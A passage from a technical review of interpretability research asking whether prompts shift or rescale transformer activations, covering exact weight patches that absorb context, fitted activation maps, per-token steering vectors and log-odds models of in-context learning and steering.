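*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) proves the result for a token at any position and for any block, including blocks that normalize their input. Innocenti and Achour tested it on five-layer transformers that had learned to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. The patched and ordinary outputs matched closely, but each position needed its own patch.

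### Gated blocks without biases

The theorem puts δ into a bias, and many recent models have none. Goldwaser and colleagues worked out a replacement for Gemma, a family of open models from Google. A Gemma block normalizes h to z, runs a gated MLP, normalizes the MLP's output and multiplies each dimension by a learned scale m:

output = h + m ⊙ f(W_gate z, W_up z)

W_gate and W_up are the two projections whose product makes the MLP gated, and f stands for everything between them and the scale. If z_C is the normalized activation with the context, the patches are

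ΔW_gate = W_gate (z_C − z) zᵀ / |z|²

ΔW_up = W_up (z_C − z) zᵀ / |z|²

Δm = δ / f(W_gate z_C, W_up z_C)

The last division is element by element. The first two patches work as before and give f the value it would have with the context. Multiplying f by the patched scale then gives m ⊙ f + δ, and adding h gives the right output.

The scale m is a gain in the plainest sense, with one factor per dimension. But the size and sign of the patch's change to each factor depend on f, the MLP's output in that dimension, as well as on what the context adds. Suppose the context adds 0.5 to one dimension of the residual stream. If f is 2 there, the scale has to rise by 0.25. If f is 0.01, it has to rise by 50, and if f is −0.01, it has to fall by 50. If f is zero, no change in the scale can reproduce the context's effect.

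The construction extends to a whole model one layer at a time. We first run the model with the full prompt and record every layer's output. We then patch the first layer so that it gives its recorded output without the prompt, feed that output to the second layer, patch the second layer in the same way, and so on.

Other architectures put δ somewhere else:

| Type of block | Parameter that absorbs δ | Change |
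|---|---|---|
| With an output bias | Bias | δ |
| Llama, Falcon | Last MLP matrix | δ yᵀ / \|y\|², where y is that matrix's input |
| Gemma | Output scale | δ / f |

GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so what the context adds through attention within a block never enters that block's MLP. This contribution is only added to the residual stream, yet the same method rewrites it as new output weights for the MLP.

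An exact patch doesn't always exist. If a block ended in an RMSNorm with a fixed scale, the MLP's contribution would have a maximum length, and δ could be longer than that. Goldwaser and colleagues prove that no change to the earlier weights could then make up for a large enough δ, but they know of no model in use with that design.

### Tests on Gemma and Falcon

For their main test, Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence Martian weather forecast by an annoyed robot. At each step they computed new weights that absorbed the prompt and everything generated so far. They ran the model with these weights and no context, then compared its logits with those of the original model. If the two models ranked different tokens highest, the researchers continued with the original model's token so that one disagreement would not affect later comparisons.

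With 32-bit numbers, the logits were almost identical and the top tokens always matched. The result held for four other prompts, and for prompts containing an image on the larger Gemma 3 4B. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the top tokens matched only 87.5% of the time. The drop came from dividing by f, which has values near zero.

A more stable version of the patch brought agreement back to 100%. It first changes the matrix just before the second normalization to get the output as close as possible to the target, then adjusts the scale to cover the small remaining difference. Falcon-7B has no scale after the MLP, so it needs no such division. Its preferred tokens matched in both number formats without the stable version.

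These tests confirm that the algebra and the code are right, and they measure the rounding error. They can't be evidence for either gain or shift, because the theorem guarantees agreement in both cases. The two versions for Gemma give the same output apart from rounding, although one puts all of δ into the scale and the other puts most of it into a matrix.

The patch can also go in different sets of layers. Patching only the final layer caused numerical problems, but patching the last few layers worked nearly as well as patching every layer. So the location of a patch isn't evidence of where in the model the context has its effect.

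### Does this make context a gain?

It doesn't, for three reasons that have little to do with transformers. The first is that the patch is specific to one token. In a model with RMSNorm, every z has about the same length, so a patch computed for one token changes another token's projections by the same vector times the cosine of the angle between their z vectors, and has no effect if they are at right angles. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore recompute all the weights for each token. This requires h_C, so they have to run the model with the context first, which means the patch can reproduce the context's effect but not predict it.

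The patch is also one of infinitely many. It only has to turn h into the right output, so adding any matrix that turns h into zero gives another patch that works. In the two-dimensional example, a patch with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) or one with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) would also have worked. On the third token, (1, −1), the first adds 2 to the result and the second subtracts 2. The theorem's patch is the smallest by the sum of its squared entries, which is a reasonable convention but not a fact about the model. With activations of 2,880 numbers, as in the larger gpt-oss model, one token determines what the patch does along one direction and leaves its effect along the other 2,879 undetermined.

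Lastly, the formula works for any h_C, so the existence of an exact patch isn't evidence that context has one particular effect rather than another. There would be an exact patch even if attention had output random numbers, as long as h wasn't zero and, for Gemma's scale, f wasn't zero in any dimension.

This counts against the additive account as much as the multiplicative one. When context lengthens the activation and RMSNorm shrinks the existing signals as a result, as in the last section, the change in those signals is a gain. But the patch uses only the difference that context makes to the normalized activation. In that section's example, the difference is (−0.74, −0.98, 1.85, 0), which doesn't show that the first two entries were scaled down while the third was added to.

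*Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that if attention is linearized, added bias terms can exactly reproduce the effect of examples in the prompt. The name "bias" may wrongly suggest that these terms only shift the computation. Without a softmax, the context contributes a sum of products of keys and values, and the current token's query multiplies that sum, including any bias added to it.

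Goldwaser and colleagues also express their patches as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model. However, they define the loss so that its slope at each step is the negative of the change they already want to make, up to a scaling factor. Any sequence of weight changes could be written this way. They caution that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm when it reads a prompt.

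This problem isn't limited to weight patches. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed causal tests of whether they matched the same network. Those tests covered more than one input, unlike the weight patches.

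The theorem establishes that a change of weights can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly for one token. Whether a single change can do so for many tokens depends on the model, and it may not be possible.

### Patches that serve many tokens

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tried to find such a change. They ran Gemma 3 1B on a handful of examples with and without an instruction, and combined the differences into a "thought patch" with two parts. The vector part is the average of δ over the examples, much as in contrastive activation addition. The matrix part is the M that minimizes

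Σᵢ |M hᵢ − W δᵢ|²

where i runs over the recorded tokens. For Gemma they use normalized activations and fit the gate and up projections separately.

A good fit still wouldn't show that context multiplies, because the formula for M has no constant term and has to express even a fixed shift as a multiplication. Fitting M to the tokens (1, 1) and (1, −1) from the earlier example gives rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). This M is exact for both tokens, even though the context only added. But at (2, 2), it adds 4 instead of 2. M is also unique only if the recorded activations span every dimension, which is unlikely with ten short examples.

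The table compares the original model, given the instruction or the dictionary, with the patched model, given neither.

| Task | Original model with prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| French word to English (similarity score) | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish word to English (similarity score) | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
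| Look up a value in an invented 4-entry dictionary | 100% | 100% |
| The same with 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The arithmetic figure is the best result from ten training steps, measured on 20 test problems, so it is somewhat inflated. When the task was rewriting toxic sentences, the patch lowered measured toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% when the instruction was in the prompt. However, the patch's rewrites were less similar to the reference answers, scoring 62.2 compared with 68.1 for the prompted rewrites.

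A fixed change of weights can thus replace a simple instruction across many inputs, which the exact theorem does not guarantee. But Mazzawi and colleagues applied the vector and the matrix together, so we can't tell from these scores how much a constant shift alone would have achieved. They also found that they could put the vector part into the preceding matrix and leave Gemma's output scale, the parameter in the exact construction that looks most like a gain, at its original value.

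The patches depended heavily on wording. When Mazzawi and colleagues asked for the same dictionary entries in different words, accuracy fell from 100% to 83.3% with 4 entries, and from 91% to 42.7% with 32. They attribute this to overfitting. If a team wrote a safety instruction into a model's weights this way and tested it only with the phrasings used to fit the patch, they could miss a similarly large failure.

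## Measuring what a change of prompt does to activations

To find out how much of a prompt's effect a constant shift can reproduce alone, which Mazzawi and colleagues' scores left open, we can fit the shift by itself and then try more flexible maps:

1. Run the same stimuli, such as stories or images, through the model under prompt A and again under prompt B.
2. Record the activation at one layer and one token position, which gives a pair of activations for each stimulus.
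3. Using some of the stimuli, fit maps of rising complexity that turn the prompt-A activation into the prompt-B activation.
4. Score each map on the stimuli left out of the fit.
5. Run the model under prompt A on those held-out stimuli, replace the activation with its mapped version, and see whether the model now does what prompt B asks.

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) applied this procedure to three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B) and three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B). The text datasets held 1,920 stories that varied in emotion and topic, 1,440 passages that varied in style and topic, and 1,247 short texts containing numbers. The image datasets held 1,600 photographs chosen for the emotions they evoke, 1,920 images of four kinds of scene in seven styles, and 1,000 everyday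 photographs from the COCO collection.

The prompt pairs fell into six groups. Some pairs consisted of open questions about two attributes of the same stimulus, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" Others used yes-or-no questions, or started from an irrelevant prompt such as "What is the capital of France?"

### The five maps

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five maps, or tiers:

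| Tier | Prompt-B activation predicted from x | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Add one vector to every activation |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Also turn or reflect the activations and scale them all equally |
| Axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Scale each dimension separately after the rotation |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Mix dimensions in any linear way |
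| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Apply a small neural network g |

Here x is the prompt-A activation, written as a row vector. From the second tier on, a and b are the mean activations under prompts A and B, so every tier includes the average shift. Q is a rotation or reflection, c is a single number, D is a diagonal matrix with one gain per dimension, and M is any matrix.

The score of a map is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / (squared difference between the A and B activations)

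A map scores 0 if it does no better than leaving the prompt-A activation unchanged, and 1 if it predicts the prompt-B activation perfectly. A tier's increment is its score minus the previous tier's score. Cheng and Kriegeskorte used five-fold cross-validation, fitting each map on four fifths of the stimuli and scoring it on the rest. An increment can be negative if a more flexible map overfits.

### How much each map explained

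Changing the prompt had little effect on activations in early layers, where the squared difference was 0.01% to 1% of the activation's squared length. This percentage grew with depth, reaching 10% to 100% in the last layers.

Translation explained the largest share. It dominated in early layers and was substantial at every depth, while the other tiers contributed mostly in the middle and late layers. The affine tier had the second-largest increment, and rotation with uniform scaling had the third. Axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear network had the smallest increments, which were roughly equal. This ranking held in all six groups of prompt pairs.

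The axis-wise increment is the study's most direct test of gain because it measures what separate gains on each dimension add beyond a shift, a rotation and a common gain. It was among the smallest increments.

Changing the prompt affected activations differently across models. In early layers, the change involved less translation in OPT-2.7B than in Llama 3 and Qwen3, and more rotation and mixing of dimensions. Among the image models, BLIP-2 showed the most translation in late layers.

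Explained variance does not measure how the stimuli are arranged relative to one another, so Cheng and Kriegeskorte also computed the distance between the activations of every pair of stimuli. They compared these distances with the differences between the correct answers. Under the prompt "How many people are in this image?", for example, images with similar counts should have similar activations.

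A translation leaves these distances unchanged, and a rotation with uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same number. So neither can bring images with similar counts closer together relative to the rest, even if it explains much of the change. Axis-wise scaling improved the arrangement somewhat. The affine map improved it far more and was the first to come close to the arrangement under prompt B. The nonlinear map did slightly better than the affine map.

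### Whether behaviour follows

In the last step, Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the activation of the final prompt token at one layer and let the model generate up to 50 tokens. They used a keyword check to score whether the output addressed the attribute prompt B asked about and whether the answer was correct. Translation alone steered the output substantially, and each more flexible map brought it closer to prompt B's output.

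The sample outputs show where translation falls short. Prompt A asked whether there were people in a photograph, and prompt B asked how many. The reference answer came from a run under prompt A with the real activation from prompt B inserted at the same place. The table shows how often each map produced the reference answer.

| Map | LLaVA-OneVision, 7 images | Qwen3-VL, 5 images |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4 | 0 |
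| Rotation with uniform scaling | 6 | 2 |
| Axis-wise scaling | 6 | 3 |
| Affine | 7 | 5 |
| Nonlinear | 7 | 5 |

With translation, Qwen3-VL kept answering that yes, there were people in the image. In another test on LLaVA-OneVision, prompt A asked for the capital of France. Translation changed the answer from "Paris" to "two" for almost every image, so the model gave a number, but one that hardly depended on the image. Rotation with uniform scaling gave the reference count for five of the seven images. These few examples illustrate the pooled result but add little to it.

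An insertion experiment also needs a control that inserts an unrelated activation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used 42 yes-or-no questions about causes, all of which Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly. Replacing the last token's activation with one from a suitable other question corrected 57% of the answers, but using one from a randomly chosen question still corrected 31%. Disrupting the activation made the model somewhat more likely to say "yes", which was sometimes the right answer. Without the control, more than half of the corrections would have looked like an effect of the inserted content.

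### When a doubled gain looks like a shift

Translation can score highly in the variance results even when the gain has changed a great deal, so those results don't show that prompts mostly add a vector.

Suppose three stimuli produce responses of 1, 2 and 3 under prompt A, and 3, 5 and 7 under prompt B. Each new response is twice the old one plus 1, so the gain has doubled. The responses rose by 2, 3 and 4, and the squares of these changes add up to 29. The best pure shift adds 3 to each response and predicts 4, 5 and 6. It misses by 1, 0 and 1, for a total squared error of 2. The shift explains 27/29, or 93%, of the squared change, leaving only 7% for the gain.

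Translation can score highly even when there is no shift at all. If 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 4 and 6, the change is a pure gain, but adding 2 to every response still explains 86% of it. For any pure gain on a single response, translation explains

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

where μ is the mean response under prompt A and σ² is its variance across stimuli. The size of the gain cancels out, so the share would be the same for a gain of 1.1 as for a gain of 10. It depends only on how far the responses lie from zero compared with how much they vary.

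The same formula holds for a whole activation under a uniform gain if the length of the mean activation replaces μ and the total variance replaces σ². If the mean is three times as long as the typical distance from it, translation explains 90% of a uniform gain. Means this large are plausible in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's data. The last token of their text prompts was part of the template, so it was the same for every stimulus, and much of its activation was probably common to all of them. Residual sinks, the dimensions that are large for most tokens, would lengthen the mean further.

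The result also depends on which tier we fit first. In the first example, fitting the shift first attributes 93% of the change to the shift. If we instead fit a pure gain first to the same three pairs of numbers, the gain is 2.43 and explains 98.5% of the change, leaving 1.5% for the shift.

One simple remedy is to report the fitted gain and shift, as in the slope-and-intercept test from neuroscience, instead of the share that each explains. Another is to subtract the average change first and score the maps only on how the change varies between stimuli. In the example, the gain explains all of that variation, which amounts to a squared error of 2, and translation explains none of it.

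Some similarity measures have the opposite problem and don't detect shifts at all. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares activations with and without a system prompt using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of activations have the same relative arrangement. In its standard linear form, CKA doesn't change when all the activations move by the same vector, rotate together or scale by the same factor. A system prompt that only added a steering vector would therefore get a perfect similarity score. The study counts layers with a score of at least 0.95 as unaffected and uses the least affected ones as controls, but these layers could still contain a large shift.

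Even a correct measure of variance doesn't show how important a feature is. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both reliably on new inputs, yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found that in 18 language models the direction that raises the logit of the predicted token lay nearly at right angles to the directions in which activations varied most. A map could therefore explain most of the variance and still miss the part that determines the next token. Also scoring each map on the log-odds between the relevant answers guards against this.

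### Why the axis-wise tier can miss a gain

The small axis-wise increment is weaker evidence against gain than it seems, because a gain that is equal in all dimensions falls in the second tier, "rotation with uniform scaling". Unequal gains can also fall in other tiers.

Consider activations with two dimensions, each with a mean of zero and the same variance. A change of prompt triples the signal along one direction and leaves the direction at right angles to it alone. Fitting the tiers in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's order divides the change as follows:

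| Direction that triples | Rotation with uniform scaling | Axis-wise scaling | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension, dimensions uncorrelated | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| First dimension, correlation of 0.8 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Halfway between the two dimensions, uncorrelated | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the top row, the procedure first applies uniform scaling, which doubles everything and explains half of the change. In the middle row, it finds a rotation of 22 degrees although nothing has rotated. It chooses the rotation that best aligns the two sets of activations before it fits separate gains, and when dimensions are correlated, a rotation can reproduce part of the effect of unequal gains. The axis-wise tier keeps that rotation, so it can't recover the true gains. Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe a dominant axis-wise increment as the signature of gain on separate dimensions. With means of zero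 and equal variances, such gain would produce that signature only if the dimensions were uncorrelated and the gains averaged about 1.

The bottom row depends on the choice of axes. Tripling the signal along a diagonal direction gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which mixes the two dimensions. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same change is a gain on one of them. Any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection combined with a stretch along perpendicular axes, as *A Framework for Joint Affine and Diffeomorphic Image Registration* (2026) notes in its work on aligning images. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that mixing across dimensions is a key part of how prompts reorganize activations, but some of that mixing could be gain along directions other than the model's own axes.

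In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's own axes matter by matching each unit in one model with its most similar unit in another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. They did much worse than the best rotation, so a gain that matters to the model's computation need not align with them.

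Splitting the fitted matrix M into a rotation and a stretch can reveal hidden gains. If the rotation is close to the identity, M is mostly a set of gains along some perpendicular axes. This requires enough data to estimate M. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, but the largest text dataset supplied only 1,536 stimuli for each fit, so the data left the effect of M undetermined in more than 2,500 dimensions. Ridge regression, the fitting method, sets M to zero in those dimensions, which erases any signal a new stimulus has there. The affine scores may therefore understate what a linear map can do. Applying ridge regression to the change between prompts instead would leave that signal intact.

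The nonlinear scores have a similar limit. The network had 512 hidden units, so its output could vary in at most 512 directions, while the affine map had no such limit. Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore treat the nonlinear increment as a lower bound.

### One token and one map for every stimulus

A single map fitted to all stimuli averages out differences in how the prompt affects them. Suppose a prompt doubles a signal in sad stories and halves it in happy ones, and the signal varies equally in both. One gain fitted to all the stories would be about 1.25, which is wrong for every story. The nonlinear tier could detect this only if the activation showed which kind of story it was and the network had learned to use that information.

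Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested whether their maps transferred between prompt wordings and between datasets. For Llama 3, maps fitted with a reworded question about emotion worked nearly as well as those fitted with the original wording, except in the earliest layers. LLaVA-OneVision's maps transferred between wordings mainly in deeper layers. Transfer between datasets was less reliable. When they fitted Llama 3's maps on the emotional stories and applied them to the passages in different styles, translation explained markedly less in deep layers than when fitted on those passages. Maps fitted on the passages transferred better to the stories. A shift measured on one kind of text may therefore be a poor estimate of the same prompt's effect on another kind.

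Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive a limit of this kind for a single attention head. Adding the right vector to one existing token exactly reproduces an extra prompt token's effect on the head's output, if the other activations are held fixed and the head's weights meet a mild condition. The vector depends on the query of the token that receives this output. It works equally well for another query only if the difference between the two queries is orthogonal to certain key directions. One added prompt token gives at most two such directions, but longer prompts usually add more. For queries that don't meet this requirement, the bound on the error grows in proportion to their distance from the set of queries that do. Measurements on OLMo 3 7B showed the same pattern.

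Measuring only the last prompt token adds another uncertainty, since a prompt also changes the activations of earlier and later tokens. But Zhu and Zhu found that, across four models and five tasks, steering only the final prompt token often kept much of the effect of steering every generated token. In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" and continued with a refusal, although the steering had already stopped. They couldn't tell whether a lasting internal state or the generated words carried the effect forward. So a mapped activation that restores the right behaviour may have done little more than produce the right first word.

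Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied only instructions without worked examples. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues report in *The Geometry of Prompting* that prompting methods can perform similarly while changing activations in different ways. The ranking of the tiers may therefore not hold for prompts that contain examples.

### Prompts act on some tokens more than others

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured a prompt's effect at every token instead of only the last one. They had a model write a response under a steering prompt, such as one encouraging sycophancy, then fed the same response through the model without that prompt and took the difference in activations at each token. Because the response is identical in both runs, the difference comes from the prompt alone.

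In Llama 3.2 3B, the prompt changed activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others. The strongest changes tended to come at punctuation between sentences and at points where the response could turn towards or away from sycophancy. Other models and traits showed similar variation. This is evidence against the first hypothesis in the report's opening table, that a prompt adds a fixed vector at constant strength, at least across a whole response. It doesn't contradict Cheng and Kriegeskorte's finding that translation explains much of the change, because they compared stimuli at a single position.

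The effect also varied with depth. Layers that contributed almost nothing of their own except at the first few tokens of the question alternated with layers that contributed more broadly. Earlier researchers had chosen the best layer for a steering vector by trial. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, that layer was either the last one with a large contribution of its own or the one right after it.

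### Replacing the prompt with a strength read from the activation

Heyman and Vandeputte suspected that a token's activation already contains the information that determines how strongly the prompt will affect it. One reason is that the activation supplies the query with which the token attends to the prompt. They therefore trained a small replacement for the prompt:

h′ = h + α max(0, w·h + k) z

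The vector z is the steering direction, and the learned vector w and constant k set the strength for each token. The experimenter chooses the overall strength α. The maximum replaces any negative learned strength with zero, so the method can leave a token unchanged. Hsu and colleagues' contextual linear activation steering also computes its coefficient from the activation, but without this cutoff.

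As in Hsu and colleagues' method, the size of the shift depends on the input. The shift acts as a gain if w points along z, but mainly strengthens weak signals if w points the opposite way. Good benchmark scores for the formula therefore support the idea that the shift's strength depends on the input, but they don't show that prompts multiply anything.

One version of the replacement acts at a single layer and another at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte trained each in two ways, either to match the activations that the prompt produces or to make the prompted response more likely. They used only examples in which the prompt had worked.

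The first benchmark tests whether a method can make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Stronger steering usually makes text less coherent, so the table compares methods at the average coherence that prompting achieved. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more of the trait. The steering methods in the table were trained to match the prompted activations, except for the average difference between activations.

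| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer, average difference | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer, learned | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength from activation, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength from activation, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

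When steering at one layer, setting the strength from the activation scored 9 to 25 points higher than using the learned constant vector. With steering at every layer, the advantage almost disappeared, and on Llama 3.2 3B the constant vectors did better. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of constant vectors to the appropriate tokens. Those layers contain the input-dependent gains described in earlier sections, so adding the same vector at every token can end up affecting some tokens more than others.

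AxBench tests 500 concepts per model and scores answers from 0 to 2. On Gemma 2 2B, the all-layer replacement scored 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731, but the replacement's answers were less relevant. On Gemma 2 9B, the replacement scored 1.120 and prompting scored 1.075. At a single layer, reading the strength from the activation raised the best score on the 2B model from 0.504 to 0.618. On the 9B model, the best scores were nearly equal, at 0.900 with this method and 0.903 with a constant vector.

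### Where one direction is not enough

Format instructions, such as answering in JSON or avoiding commas, were harder to replace. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the instruction, across 12 instruction types from the IFEval benchmark. The prompts for the steering methods did not include the instruction.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
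| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer, trained on responses | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Strength from activation, one layer, trained on activations | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| Strength from activation, one layer, trained on responses | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Strength from activation, all layers, trained on responses | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
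| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Heyman and Vandeputte kept α at 1 here instead of tuning it, which may partly explain why the constant vector at one layer did so little. For several types of instruction, training to match the prompt's activations hardly reduced the error, which suggests that moving the activations along one direction can't reproduce what those prompts do. Training on the responses worked much better, because the replacement could then produce the right output without matching the prompt's activations. A model's success at following an instruction is therefore poor evidence that an intervention changes the activations as a prompt would.

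Five of the 12 types contain a value, such as the number of sections to include, and a single trained direction cannot take that value as input. With those types excluded, the all-layer replacement trained on responses beat prompting on three of the four models, but prompting still won on Gemma 2 9B, 85.4% to 78.1%. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest allowing several directions. That would bring the method closer to the affine map, the first of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's tiers that could nearly reproduce the arrangement of stimuli under a new prompt.

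For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, where one direction per layer worked well, the all-layer replacement matched the prompt's activations closely. From layer 10 on, its activations were closer to the original prompt's than those from an equivalent prompt with different wording. But its learned vectors were quite different from those of the constant all-layer method, even in layers where both methods matched the prompt well. Training adjusted the vectors at all layers together, so the vector at one layer doesn't necessarily describe what the prompt does there. To study a particular layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend keeping the prompt in place and replacing its effect at that layer alone.

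## Testing whether context changes the response to the same push

The maps in the last section compare activations under two prompts, so they describe what a prompt has already done. Gain is the slope of a response, and an experimenter can also measure it directly by supplying the input:

1. Choose an edit, such as a steering vector at one layer, and a set of contexts.
2. Apply the edit in each context at several sizes, including zero and negative ones.
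3. Record the same output every time, such as the log-odds between two answers.
4. For each context, plot the output against the size of the edit and fit a straight line over the range where the points follow one.

The line for context c is

y = b(c) + g(c) m

where m is the steering coefficient, b(c) is the output without the edit, and g(c) is the slope. If only b(c) differs, the lines are parallel and context adds to the push. If the slopes differ but share a sign, context scales the push's effect. If some slopes are positive and others negative, turning a signal up or down can't account for the difference. The slope covers everything between the edited layer and the output, so it doesn't reveal which component changed.

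### Why the scale of measurement matters

A shift that is constant on one scale can look like a change of gain on another. The table shows the effect of a push that adds 2 nats to the log-odds of an answer in each of three contexts.

| Probability before | Probability after | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

On a plot of probabilities, the push would appear six times as strong in the second context as in the first. The ratio is larger for very small pushes, because the slope of probability against log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50 and 0.0099 at 0.01.

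Log-odds are usually the better choice because they come straight from the model's logits. But a push that makes an answer more likely in one context and less likely in another does so on either scale.

Averaging probabilities across questions can also make the gain appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose a model's log-odds on two questions are −2 and 2 nats, which gives an average probability of 0.50. Adding 2 nats to each raises the average to 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05 nats. If both questions had started at 0, the same push would have raised the average from 0.50 to 0.88, a change of the full 2 nats in log-odds. A context that spreads the questions apart in this way therefore seems to nearly halve the gain, even though every question moved by the same amount. Computing the log-odds for each question before averaging avoids this error.

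### The strongest additive account

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that prompts and steering vectors both add to the log-odds of a latent concept, such as a persona the model might adopt. They start from Bayes' rule, by which the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. In their model, examples in the prompt supply the evidence, and steering changes the prior:

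log-odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

- m is the steering coefficient, and a is the effect of one unit of steering.
- b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples.
- N is the number of examples in the prompt that show the persona.
- γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α reduces the weight of later examples.

The steering term is based on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the model's belief in the concept is a logistic function of the activation's component along that direction. Adding the direction then moves the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the starting activation. The equation has no term that multiplies m by N, so the number of examples can't change the effect of the push.

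The model makes three predictions. The probability of answering as the persona would should follow an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) grows, and another as m grows. The two effects should also add, so one can calculate how many examples it takes for the persona to become the more likely choice:

N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the persona's probability reaches 0.5 after 16 examples without steering, after about 7 with m = 1, and after about 28 with m = −1. Steering with m = 1 adds 2 nats to the log-odds regardless of the number of examples. It raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.018 with no examples, from 0.50 to 0.88 with 16, and from 0.9999 to almost exactly 1 with 100. On the probability scale, the same push therefore seems to have a large effect at 16 examples and very little at 0 or 100.

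Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Three sets were about psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two were about nihilistic beliefs. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and steered the model with vectors made by contrastive activation addition. For each set, they fitted the four constants to the average probabilities at some steering strengths, then predicted the averages at the others. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the measurements.

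| Model | Probabilities | Crossover points N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 on Llama 3.1 70B. It was 0.96 on a task in which the prompt taught the model to swap sentiment labels, and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show.

Four constants predict a grid of results, which is good evidence that addition in log-odds is a close approximation for this kind of context. But these correlations are a weak test for a change of slope, because probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly depend on the slope. If 100 examples halved the effect of the push in the example above, the log-odds would be 10 instead of 11, and the probability would change by less than 0.0001. A sharper test would let *a* vary with *N* and check whether the predictions improve.

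In Llama 3.1 8B, the straight line also held only up to steering coefficients of about 3 for the first three personas and 1.5 for the nihilistic beliefs. With much stronger steering, the answers drifted towards chance, even after many examples.

Examples that all point the same way are also only one kind of context. In Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility tests, an opposing system prompt seemed to weaken the vector's effect even in log-odds, which an additive model wouldn't predict. It also wouldn't predict the result from Mohammadpour and Franke's small transformers, where the same push had a larger effect when the context contained more evidence.

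Bigelow and colleagues also found a sign that examples do more than add a fixed shift. The steering vector, which represents the difference between the two answers, was longer and pointed in a noticeably different direction when they computed it from prompts that already contained an example than when they computed it from prompts without examples.

### Slopes that differ between inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had already measured slopes for individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 multiple-choice datasets at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and defined steerability as the slope of the logit difference between the two answers against the steering coefficient. Because they used logits, the squeezing of probabilities near 0 and 1 can't explain their results.

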